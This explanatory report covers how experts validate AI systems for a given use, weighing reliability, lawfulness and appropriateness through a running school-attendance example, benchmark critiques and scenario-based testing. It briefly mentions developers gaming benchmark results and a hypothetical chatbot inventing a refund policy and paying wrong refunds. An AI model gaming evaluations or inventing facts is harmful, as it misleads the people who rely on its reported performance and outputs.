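# Expert Judgement of Context in Validating AI Systems: Reliability, Lawfulness and Appropriateness

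## What is validated, by whom, and what context means

Validating an AI system means checking that it is fit for a particular intended use. Organisations do this before they put a system to use, and careful ones repeat it while the system is running. Schools, hospitals, banks, armies and government departments have reason to validate their systems, because a system that does well in its developer's tests can still fail where people use it, break the law there, or do something that the people there will not accept. Tests supply much of the evidence, but human experts have to judge the rest, and they contribute to the tests too. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to use human judgement in choosing both what to measure and what score is good enough.

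### Verification and validation

Engineers pair validation with verification, which means checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose a school district orders software that predicts from school records which pupils are likely to drop out, so that counsellors can phone their families in time. The contract requires the software to identify at least 80 per cent of the pupils who dropped out in five years of old records. The supplier tests it on those records, it identifies 84 per cent, and verification is complete. But the software may reach that figure only once the spring marks are in, when most pupils who drop out have already stopped coming. The counsellors needed the names in October, a requirement nobody had written into the contract.

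NIST uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of validation, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, a validator therefore has to know the use case, the context and the needs of the particular organisation, whereas a verifier can work from the specification. A draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), the two bodies that jointly write international standards for computing, ties validation to the "implied and explicit needs" of users and organisations. The October deadline was an implied need that a counsellor would have mentioned early on.

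People can validate a system only for a particular use under particular conditions, so a certificate that doesn't state the use omits most of the information. Reliability also depends on context, because it means how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which people will use it. The ISO definition that NIST adopts ends with "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

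*Article 3* of the EU AI Act also defines an AI system's "performance" by its use, as the ability to achieve its intended purpose. That purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and it is the provider who sets it, in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the school district starts using the drop-out scores to ration places on a summer course, the supplier's evidence concerns a different use, and the district has to validate again.

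Sources define testing, evaluation, verification and validation differently, so it is safer to look at what reviewers did than at what they called it. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for data on which they tune a model during development, which has little to do with whether a system is fit for a particular use. The EU AI Act also uses the term in this sense. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government teams, uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it. NIST treats evaluation as the general term, verification and validation as evaluations with different goals, and testing as one method among many. It was still asking for public comment on the definitions of all four terms when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August 2026.

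### The model and the system around it

The public uses AI models only as parts of larger systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), makes a similar distinction. It describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it, including document retrieval, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that the model can operate.

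The same weakness in a model can cause different failures as more is built on it. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on that model may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version that can act on accounts may pay out the wrong refund. This is why Singapore AISI cautions that a high public leaderboard ranking does not guarantee fitness for deployment. An assessment can also leave out the infrastructure around the model. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but checks only the model, so its findings do not describe the security of the whole system.

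Courts have also had to distinguish an application from its underlying model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese prosecution in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had drawn out the model's behaviour.

Whether staff belong to the system is less settled. Sun and colleagues trace the confusion to a 2019 definition from the OECD, whose wording many regulators have borrowed. In that definition, a system includes "actuators", the parts that act on the world, and an actuator can be a person. Read strictly, this means a program that computes credit scores is a complete AI system only together with the bank staff who approve or refuse the loans. This makes it hard for legislators to assign duties. A reviewer can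 mostly avoid the problem by assessing everything that affects what happens to the person being scored. In the school district, that includes the model's score, the cut-off above which a name goes on the list, the counsellor who phones, and the rule for what to do when no one answers, so two districts can run the same model and have different systems. Sociotechnical assessment is this broader kind of assessment, which covers a system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it.

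### Three questions

A review of a proposed use has three questions to answer:

1. Does it work here? This is the question of reliability.
2. Is it lawful here? Lawfulness is whether the use complies with the law that applies to it.
3. Is it acceptable here? Appropriateness is whether a use that works and is lawful is also acceptable and fitting, given the setting and the people affected.

The closest precedent is a set of 2019 guidelines in which a European Commission expert group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Standards Hub's summary, on its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page, describes each of these as "necessary but not sufficient". Small variations on the school district example show why.

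Suppose the scores are accurate and the law lets the school use its own records. But many families in the district belong to a community whose children the state once took into care in large numbers. A call from an official about a child "at risk" frightens these families, and some stop sending their children to school. This makes the use of the scores unacceptable, even though it works and is lawful.

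Now suppose the parents welcome the calls, and the scores are accurate because the software uses the school nurse's notes, which the law there reserves for treatment. Using the notes this way is unlawful even if the parents are grateful.

In the next district, the software does not use the nurse's notes and the parents support it. The system has no other problems, but it does not work there. Many of the parents are seasonal farm workers whose children change schools twice a year. The software counts each transfer as an absence, so counsellors spend the autumn chasing pupils who are doing fine at another school.

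A test on local records would have exposed the trouble with transfers but not the trouble with the nurse's notes, which might even have raised the score. No quantity of school records would have revealed the families' fear. A strong answer to one question cannot make up for a failure on another, so a review that averages them into one mark hides information the decision-maker needs. NIST similarly says that the trustworthiness of an AI system, which includes qualities such as safety, privacy and fairness, is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Analysts can show that two of these qualities conflict and by how much, but according to NIST, how to settle the conflict depends on the values at play in the setting.

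The question of acceptability includes whether to use AI at all, which comes before the choice of product. NIST holds everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool for a given context or purpose". The district might do better to hire another counsellor than to use AI.

### Four kinds of context

Context of use means the people, place, task, institution, law and culture in which a system will operate. NIST asks organisations to understand and document it, including the system's intended purposes, the "laws, norms and expectations" particular to the context, and the settings in which the system will run. Distinguishing four kinds of context is useful because they need different reviewers.

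Situational context means the circumstances in which a system is used: who operates it, with what equipment, how much time they have and what else they are doing. For example, a counsellor with four hundred pupils and one free hour a week can act on a list of five names, but a list of sixty is of little use even if every name is right.

Cultural context is the shared meanings, manners and expectations that shape how people interpret what a system does. A flawlessly translated text message that addresses a parent by first name can be friendly in one community and disrespectful in another.

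Legal context is the statutes, regulations, court decisions and contracts that govern the system's use. One jurisdiction may bar the school from accessing the nurse's notes while a neighbouring one allows it, so whether the same software is lawful can depend on where the school is.

Political context is who has power over the system and its results, what is in dispute around it, and who stands to gain or lose. If the district has to close one of two schools, a list of likely drop-outs, sorted by school, could be used to argue for closing the one with more names. Its head teacher would then have a motive to change how staff record absences. NIST's list has no separate entry for politics. Reviewers probably find political context the most awkward kind to write down, since the organisation paying for the review is often a party to the dispute.

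Each of the four bears on more than one question. The dispute over closing a school is political, but once it leads staff to record absences differently, it damages the data and the system stops working. Context also changes over time. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because the environment in which an AI system operates can change, and some systems change too. Researchers disagree about how much of this context can be captured in data and tests.

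### Who the reviewers are

No single profession covers all three questions of reliability, lawfulness and appropriateness. According to NIST, in most AI supply chains the developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and context but lacks the technical insight. A review has to combine both kinds of knowledge.

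Domain experts have training or experience in the field where the system will be used, such as clinicians, linguists, engineers or, in the running example, school counsellors. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* describes them as guiding design and helping the testing and impact-assessment teams interpret a system's output. Lawyers work out which law applies and whether the use complies with it, and they are most useful early. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to consult their legal services from the concept stage of an automation project.

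Social scientists study how people behave around a system, which may differ from the behaviour described in its manual. Many evaluators already borrow from psychology and anthropology for this, as NIST notes, usually losing some precision. Another group has first-hand experience of the setting but may have no credentials. Some of them will operate the system. Others, such as the parent who gets the call, will only be affected by it, and user testing misses them because, as NIST observes, affected people do not necessarily interact with the system.

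Canada has a procedure for this, set out in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The guide calls for reviewers with technical expertise, such as statistics or machine learning, and with ethical expertise, in which it includes privacy, public policy and human-centred design. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant work experience. They check the department's own impact assessment (a documented study, made before use, of how a system may affect people and their rights), then the data, fairness, privacy, security and staff training, and whether the model suits its intended use. The department publishes their report, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. Qualified experts are compulsory for all but the lowest-impact systems, whereas the guide only recommends including members of affected groups in consultations "where possible".

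### Reviewing a system and approving its decisions

Expert review examines an AI system as a whole, before use and at intervals afterwards. "Human oversight" often refers instead to a person who approves or rejects each output, which engineers call a human in the loop. Because the two are easy to confuse, an organisation that has one may believe it has both.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making treats expert review of a system and human involvement in its decisions as separate requirements. The 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025 according to its *Progress on AI in government*, sorts systems into four levels of impact. At level II, a department must have at least one qualified expert review the system before launch, after which the system may decide cases with no direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the expert review is still required, and a human must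 also make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also applies to partly automated decisions, so a department cannot avoid it by giving an officer the last word.

The separation makes sense because a person who approves decisions sees them one at a time. The counsellor going down the list can notice that a particular boy has moved away, but will have trouble noticing that the software flags farm workers' children at three times the rate of other pupils, and has no authority to rule on the nurse's notes. Reviewers can look at the whole list. They can also look at the counsellor's situation, because the counsellor is part of the system under review. They should find out, for example, if the counsellor has eight seconds per name and a supervisor who dislikes disagreement.

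The definition of validation that makes review necessary before use also makes it necessary during use. Canadian departments have to update the impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. The UK framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, recommends retesting whenever the model or its data changes. A system put to a new use needs to be reviewed again even if its code is the same.

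Validation follows roughly this order. Reviewers decide how much of the context can go into data and tests, describe the setting, and test the system in it. They choose experts and collect their ratings, taking extra care when the system is used across languages and cultures. Lawyers decide whether the use is lawful, and military systems raise separate legal questions. The next step is to judge whether the use is appropriate, and the last is to weigh expert opinion against test results and reach a decision. Professional standards, including those on certification and independence, apply to the reviewers throughout.

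## Whether context can be captured in data and tests

Suppose the school district buys a second program, which reads the daily attendance registers and flags pupils who seem to be playing truant. An attendance officer then writes to the parents, and parents who receive a third letter are fined. The supplier tested the tool on five years of the district's registers, and its results matched the officer's judgement about 19 times out of 20. In its first year of use, it still makes serious errors involving a religious festival, a flood and a protest.

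### Three reasons context goes missing

In spring, sixty pupils stay at home for Eid and the tool flags all of them. The officer has always known not to write to these families, but the registers use one mark for every unexplained absence, so the festival doesn't appear in the data. Some of the tool's disagreements with the officer in the supplier's test fell on earlier Eids, but nobody had sorted them by date. Recording this context solves most of the problem. The district can add a calendar of festivals and a code for the reason parents give, then run the test again.

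In November the river floods and closes a bridge, and 140 pupils on the far bank miss nine days. The five years of registers contained no flood. The supplier could add registers from a district that had one, which would help with floods, but the next disruption may be a bus strike or an outbreak of measles. This context was unsampled because circumstances vary too much for anyone to collect them all beforehand. More data helps, but slowly. Five school years come to about 950 days. If a kind of disruption has probability p of occurring on any given day, independently of other days, the chance of seeing none in 950 days is (1 − p)⁹⁵⁰. That chance falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 1 in 317, so five years without a disruption can't rule out one that comes about every two school years.

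In March, two hundred older pupils leave at noon to march against the closure of their school. The attendance policy defines truancy as absence "without good reason". The head teacher thinks the march is a good reason, but the district office, which proposed the closure, disagrees. This part of the context is undecided until someone with authority rules on it, so the registers cannot contain it. A tester therefore has no correct answers against which to score the tool on those two hundred absences. Records of past rulings might show how the district would probably rule, but a prediction would not settle whether the pupils were truant.

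### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The festival was easy to add because the officer could name it when someone asked. Much of what skilled people know is harder to put into words, according to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how. Polanyi distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it to attend to something else. A doctor looking at a patient attends to the illness and relies on many small signs to see it. The doctor is aware of the signs only through what they contribute to the whole, and so may be unable to list them. This is why medical students who have learned the symptoms from a textbook still have to learn diagnosis at the bedside.

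Polanyi's other example was faces. British police at the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness assembled a likeness from these, but it was still only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, went further and argued that even written rules depend on tacit knowledge. A cyclist who tilts by an angle a must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/a, where v is the speed, but nobody learns to ride from this formula. Similarly, someone who has memorised a driving manual must still work out in a car what the instructions refer to, and can drive well only once they no longer have to concentrate on the text.

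This is a serious problem for a specification, which has to state its rules, but less so for a test, which needs only cases and verdicts. The attendance officer can judge five hundred absences without explaining any of them, and the district can count how often the tool agrees with her. Machine-learning systems also learn from examples, so engineers could build software that recognises faces although nobody could write down how people do it.

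But the clues have to be in the data. The officer might be able to tell from a mother's voice on the phone that a boy is at home minding a baby. The registers don't record what she heard, so five thousand of her verdicts would be no more useful than five hundred.

### Rules that run out

The protest raises a different difficulty, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) with a rule against vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but people can argue about roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Logic cannot settle the debatable cases, because the dispute is over whether the word applies.

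Hart later called this feature of rules their "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he traces it to two handicaps of human lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are indeterminate. The council that banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but had never considered whether it preferred quiet to children enjoying electric toy cars. A judge therefore has no aim to discover on that point, and someone has to weigh the interests when such a case arises.

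The flood and the protest correspond fairly closely to these handicaps, and Hart also connects the two. Lawmakers leave some questions open because they did not foresee them. A school board that spent an afternoon imagining unusual absences could settle many of them in advance, so better foresight reduces the number of undecided cases.

However, settling everything in advance also decides cases that nobody has considered. A lawmaker can freeze the meaning of a word by treating a few features as decisive, which, according to *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, settles future cases "in the dark". Software suppliers can easily do the same. If the supplier defines truancy as any absence without a medical note, every row in the test has a correct answer and the tool may score 99 per cent. But the definition also counts the two hundred marchers as truants, even though nobody considered marches when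 writing it.

Fixed rules work well in some areas. Hart's example is the rule against killing, which needs only a few exceptions because very little else about a situation changes how people regard a killing. Similarly, a reviewer can trust a test more when few further facts could change the right answer. When a six-year-old hasn't arrived at school and her parents believe she is there, hardly any further fact would stop the school from ringing them, so a test of whether the tool catches such cases is good evidence. A test is weaker evidence in the marchers' case, where half a dozen further facts could change the answer.

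### Context that changes with use

Both the festival and the flood exist whether or not the district has a tool. Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, argued that context in general is not like this. He was a computer scientist writing about devices with sensors, whose designers defined context by lists such as location, time and the identity of people nearby. Behind the lists he found four assumptions:

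- Context is information, which a program can store.
- Designers can say in advance what belongs to it.
- What belongs to it stays the same from one occasion to the next.
- It is separate from the activity that goes on within it.

Dourish rejected all four. He argued that a fact becomes context when people treat it as relevant to what they are doing, and that they work out what is relevant as they go. Two people discussing a book, for example, ignore where they are sitting until one of them remarks that the place is too public, and then they talk about the place.

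Something similar could happen to the district's new code for festivals. Once parents noticed that the word "Eid" stops the letters, a few would give it as the reason for a whole week's absence, and the officer would start asking which days they meant. The code would then no longer mean what it did when the supplier tested it. Earlier registers could not have shown this change, because the tool itself would have caused it.

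Dourish argues from a theory of social life and from studies of conversation. His strongest claim, that context is not the kind of thing a program can represent, is difficult to test, and not everyone in his field went so far. In *A Historical View of Context*, Chalmers (2004) counts people's past activity as part of their present context, and software can log at least some of that activity. A reviewer needs only the weaker claim that any list of relevant facts drawn up before launch will be incomplete and that parts of it will go out of date. The festival code supports this weaker claim.

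*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) made the argument more practical. Its main example is software that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. The paper names five traps that follow from this habit, and the table applies them to the attendance tool.

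| Trap | What designers leave out | In the school district | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on the output | The officer ignores flags for families she knows | Yes, if someone records what she does |
| Portability | Differences between the old setting and the new one | A tool built for a city treats harvest absences as truancy | Yes, if it comes from the new district |
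| Formalism | Meanings that no formula can fix | "Good reason" becomes "has a medical note" | Only after someone has chosen a meaning |
| Ripple effect | Changes that the system itself causes | Parents learn which excuses stop the letters | Only once the tool is running |
| Solutionism | The option of using no technology | An extra school bus might do more than letters | It can inform the choice |

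The framing trap can undermine a guarantee that is sound in theory. A supplier may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain percentage as long as courts use its thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But Selbst and colleagues point out that judges do not follow the scores consistently. If judges depart from the scores more often for one group of defendants, the guarantee may be meaningless.

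Selbst and colleagues accept that good modelling can capture enough context to support useful claims about fairness. They think refining a model cannot be enough when people dispute the concept or keep changing it, or when the setting is too complex to model or depends on things nobody can measure. These two situations are close to Hart's two handicaps, although Selbst and colleagues reach them from computer science. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns their traps into questions for project teams, such as which values might get less attention because nobody can quantify them.

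### What benchmark scores leave out

Suppliers often support their claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. Regulators rely on them too. The EU AI Act refers to benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). This review, by researchers at the European Commission's research centre, covers about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and groups the complaints under nine headings, from poor documentation of the data to developers gaming the results.

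*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows the flood problem among 210 safety benchmarks, which it sorts by the kind of risk each one tests. Of these, 170 check only for known risks, mostly with prompts fixed in advance, and 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks, such as the drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data. Two look for failures that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 list the risks they leave out.

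Of these benchmarks, 79 per cent also rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which do not reflect how serious a failure is. Under this scoring, a needless letter to a family at Eid and a missed six-year-old each count as one error.

Benchmarks also often measure concepts that have no agreed definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half of 445 language-model benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none. With repeated use, a benchmark's scores can become the accepted definition. The paper gives the example of a popular benchmark for toxic language that uses a single automated scoring service. Developers came to treat the service's scores as the standard for toxicity despite its known biases, so the scores now define what counts as offensive, although no accountable body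 chose that definition.

Even an accurate score describes only what a model produces. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that perhaps the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it cannot show how people interpret an output or what they do with it.

These criticisms make a high benchmark score weak evidence that a system suits a particular school, but they are a reason to run a local test at least as much as a reason to call in an expert. Eriksson and colleagues collected their papers by following citations outward from one well-known critique, and kept only papers mainly concerned with criticism. Their review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often it does. The count by Yu and colleagues is more systematic, but it describes how researchers design benchmarks, not how often systems with good scores went on to fail. Neither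 review compares benchmarks with expert judgement, which might have done worse. The critics are also writing about general-purpose benchmarks, and several of their objections don't apply to a test on the district's own registers.

### The case for better tests

Polanyi accepted that people can make some of their tacit knowledge explicit by attending to the details, and a defender of testing can start from this concession. He describes experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks but could not correctly identify the syllables that triggered them. In a later experiment, some subjects did identify the signals and then deliberately avoided the shocks.

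The district can do something similar by reviewing every case in which the tool and the officer disagree, asking her what she noticed, and recording that kind of information from then on. Developers now write experts' reasons into the instructions of AI judges, language models that grade other systems' outputs. The method has limits, and management writers have oversold it. *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* accuses the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka of an "egregious misrepresentation" of Polanyi for claiming that organisations could convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Polanyi thought such analysis was useful but always incomplete.

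Testers can also put more of the setting into the test. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the situation comes up in real use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied the formula to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxic language. The refusal rates differed by less than three percentage points, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries, against 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. A school would need figures from its own pupils, which it could collect. Schwartz and colleagues criticise benchmarks but want more testing, including trials with ordinary users and organised attempts to make a system fail.

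A test can even represent disagreement. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares the spread of a model's answers to questions about values with the spread of people's answers in the World Values Survey, an international poll, so no single answer has to count as correct. A district could similarly survey parents about the march. If 60 per cent called it a good reason for absence, the board would learn something important but would still have to decide about the fines.

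Experts also see only part of the context. An officer who has worked in the district for five years has seen no more floods than the registers record, and Hart's point about ignorance of fact was about human beings. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements of judges and probation officers are open to bias, which is why people wanted software. Asking experts to explain their judgements may not correct this, since a skilled person may have what Polanyi called "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how the skill works. A count across several thousand cases might show that the officer writes less often to families on streets she knows, even though she could sincerely deny it.

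The sceptical arguments are also partly about older machines. Dourish wrote about devices that stored a location and a time, and Selbst and colleagues about models that take in a fixed set of coded variables. Current language models can process ordinary prose. An attendance tool built on one could use the parent's email about Eid, the flood warning, the attendance policy and the head teacher's letter about the march. Nobody would have to add a column for festivals, and the supplier's data would not need to include a flood as long as the tool received news of this one. The tool could also send a parent a question about which days the family was away. According to Dourish, people establish what is relevant through this kind of exchange.

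This considerably weakens the arguments from unrecorded and unsampled context. But some of what the officer knows, such as how the mother sounded on the phone, will never be in writing. The tool also becomes harder to validate. When it read six attendance codes, a reviewer could check how it handled each one. Nobody can list all the emails that parents might send, so the reviewer has to test whether the tool copes with surprises in general, perhaps by inventing fifty disruptions that the supplier has never seen. A good result is stronger evidence the more closely the invented disruptions resemble the ones that eventually happen, so an experienced officer is probably the best person to invent them.

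### Judgements that need a responsible person

A language model could write a careful opinion on whether the march was a good reason for absence, and it might reason better than the board, but that would not settle the case. Hart wrote that when applying a rule to a doubtful case, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", with all the practical consequences. Families who face a fine need to know who made the decision, hear that person's reasons and have some way of challenging them. This argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at the task, so progress in AI doesn't weaken it.

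This argument covers less than people sometimes claim. Whether the bridge was closed is a matter of fact, and the district should use the most reliable method of finding out, whether or not it involves a person. The argument also supports giving the decision to someone with authority rather than to an expert. An elected board whose members know little about attendance may be the right body to rule on the march, with the officer advising them. But a board that approves the software's recommendations without reading them is only nominally responsible for the decisions.

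People don't have to decide every case separately, either. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes two ways legal systems deal with matters too varied for a simple rule. A legislature can require something vague, such as a "fair rate", and leave a specialist body to work out what that means for each industry. Or it can ask people to take reasonable care and let the courts correct them afterwards.

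The district could leave the matter to head teachers and hear appeals, but testers would then have no correct answers to test against until enough appeals had been decided. Or the board could rule that a march counts as a good reason if a parent has given permission. Schools can record permission, so the tool could apply this rule and testers could check that it does so correctly. The board would have to reconsider the rule when some pupils got permission for the march but went somewhere else instead.

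## Describing the setting and testing in it

The attendance officer could have told the supplier about Eid before the first letter went out, but nobody asked her. To describe a setting, a review team has to ask the right people such questions early and record the answers so that someone can check them. Researchers published three methods for this in 2026, but they are too new to have much of a track record. Two older kinds of study, observation in clinics and a randomised trial, show what testing in the real setting adds.

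### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The team first needs to decide how far beyond the software to look. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers, each of which takes in more of the context:

- **Capability** covers the system's outputs and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. For the attendance tool, this includes how often its flags match the officer's verdicts.
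- **Human interaction** covers what happens when people use the system, and for whom it works well. The officer may stop questioning flags near the end of a long list, or parents may misread the letter.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system. Over a few years, the letters might reduce truancy across the district, or make families trust the schools less.

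Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels its content as synthetic, so evaluators have to study people. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as whether a country has fact-checkers and other institutions that people turn to for reliable information.

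A team can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed safety evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023 and found that most covered the capability layer and few covered the other two. Systemic effects are the hardest to study before launch, since some appear only when many people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. For example, the school district might look at a neighbouring district that began sending automated letters three years ago.

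A team can use the layers to decide where to look, but it still has to find out what matters in each one. For example, over-reliance on the tool is a serious worry if one tired officer handles every flag, but a minor one if a teacher who knows the child checks each flag.

### Asking people what matters

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for turning people's vague concerns into things evaluators can observe. The team starts by collecting organisation charts, policies, logs, system documents and the rules that apply to the system. It also lists the people to involve: those who decide whether to adopt the system, those who will use it or be accountable for it, and those who stand to gain or lose from how evaluators set the criteria.

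The work then has three parts:

1. The team asks people what matters to them, through interviews, workshops and surveys. Language models can summarise the documents and suggest topics, but documents rarely mention time pressure or unofficial workarounds, so the team also has to talk to staff. Since people cannot always put into words what they know, it helps to watch them work too.
2. It groups the answers and defines a "construct", meaning a property to measure, for each group. A manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes a construct called productivity.
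3. It writes down how the system's output could plausibly lead to each consequence, and what an observer could see along the way. Holmes and colleagues call this path a linking mechanism.

The result is a Context Brief, a document that lists the people involved, the points at which they make decisions, the constraints they work under, the constructs and the remaining unknowns. For each unknown, the team notes whether a test on a computer could answer it or someone has to observe the system in use.

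Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with a railway that has 1,000 employees and hires controllers across 20 regions. Its new software ranks the applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. Recruiters in a hurry may accept the top names by default, which no test of the ranking would reveal. The brief therefore lists questions to answer on site, including how often recruiters override the ranking, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application.

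The railway is imaginary, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real deployments to future work. They expect difficulties with incomplete documentation and office politics, which can limit what people will put on record. The example's outcomes are also supposed to include what matters to job candidates, but the interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief does not list candidates as stakeholders. A rejected applicant might care most about whether a person had read the application, and nobody in those interviews had much reason to bring this up.

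### From use cases to test scenarios

Before a concern such as "over-reliance under time pressure" can be tested, someone has to write a situation in which it could happen. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University and tried it on the US financial sector.

The work began with a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad), and the measures of success. "Users" includes indirect ones, such as the applicant whose loan a bank officer is assessing. In video meetings of about an hour, seventeen experts from financial organisations discussed their most important uses of AI. The meetings produced six use cases, including drafting reports of suspicious transactions and helping call-centre staff.

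A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded the six use cases in three stages. It wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures for each, and finally a short story with an objective for the evaluators. Two researchers checked everything after each stage to catch unrealistic titles before they became full scenarios. The process produced 107 scenarios, about 18 per use case.

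In one possible scenario for the attendance tool, a school bus breaks down on the first day of term and the driver phones only one of the three schools on the route. The officer opens her list at 9.40 and finds 31 names. Testers would check whether the tool flags all 31 pupils, and whether she notices that they share a bus before she writes to their parents.

The trial shows that a small team can produce many detailed scenarios this way. Choong and colleagues did not compare them with scenarios written by a model without experts, so the trial doesn't show whether the experts' involvement made them better. They also wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but have not formally tested it with experts.

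The choice of experts also left customer-facing uses out of the starting set, though these worried the experts most. The experts kept stressing that banks "can't get it wrong" with customers, yet every use they described was internal. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing uses, or that the industry has avoided them out of caution.

### How much of the setting a test covers

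It is hard to judge how thorough a set of 107 scenarios is without a list of what it leaves out. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, propose a way to calculate coverage. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable map of the concepts in a field and the relationships between them. Their example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. They start from an existing ontology of infectious disease and add facts about a real outbreak in 2019.

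The method needs three kinds of expert. The domain experts in this example are epidemiologists, doctors and community health educators, who also represent the public. Evaluation operators know how to run a test, and organisational experts know how people use the system. They work through six steps:

1. The domain experts map the field and state who will use the system, under what conditions, and what is out of scope.
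2. The team writes requirements and breaks each into acceptance criteria, which a judge can answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Experts give more weight to criteria where failure would do more harm.
3. Software generates situations from the map and discards impossible ones, such as a person who is immune to measles but has had neither the disease nor the vaccine. The experts approve the test plan.
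4. The operators put the questions to the system and keep its responses.
5. Domain experts judge the responses. They also record whether each criterion captured the right thing and whether there was enough evidence.
6. The team reports how much it tested and how well the system did, and the domain experts sign the report.

The requirement "Do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to check. One criterion under it is that the chatbot must ask about measles vaccination when the person's vaccination status is unknown. In the example, someone asks if public transport is safe, and the chatbot replies that it generally is for people who wash their hands and avoid anyone visibly ill. This reply fails the criterion because it doesn't ask about vaccination. It also fails a second criterion because it deals only with contact, and measles spreads through the air.

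Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the experts have judged:

coverage = total weight of the judged criteria ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose the attendance tool has four criteria: noticing that a young child has not arrived (weight 5), festivals (weight 3), late registers (weight 1) and the wording of letters (weight 1). A team that tests all but the first has tested three of the four criteria, but its coverage is only 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent. The tool could pass all three tests with half of what matters still untested. Hollek and colleagues therefore report coverage and results side by side and never combine them. Their imaginary chatbot has 62 per cent coverage. It passes 71 per cent of the criteria tested and fails 22 per cent, with 7 per cent undetermined, and they judge it unfit for use in the outbreak.

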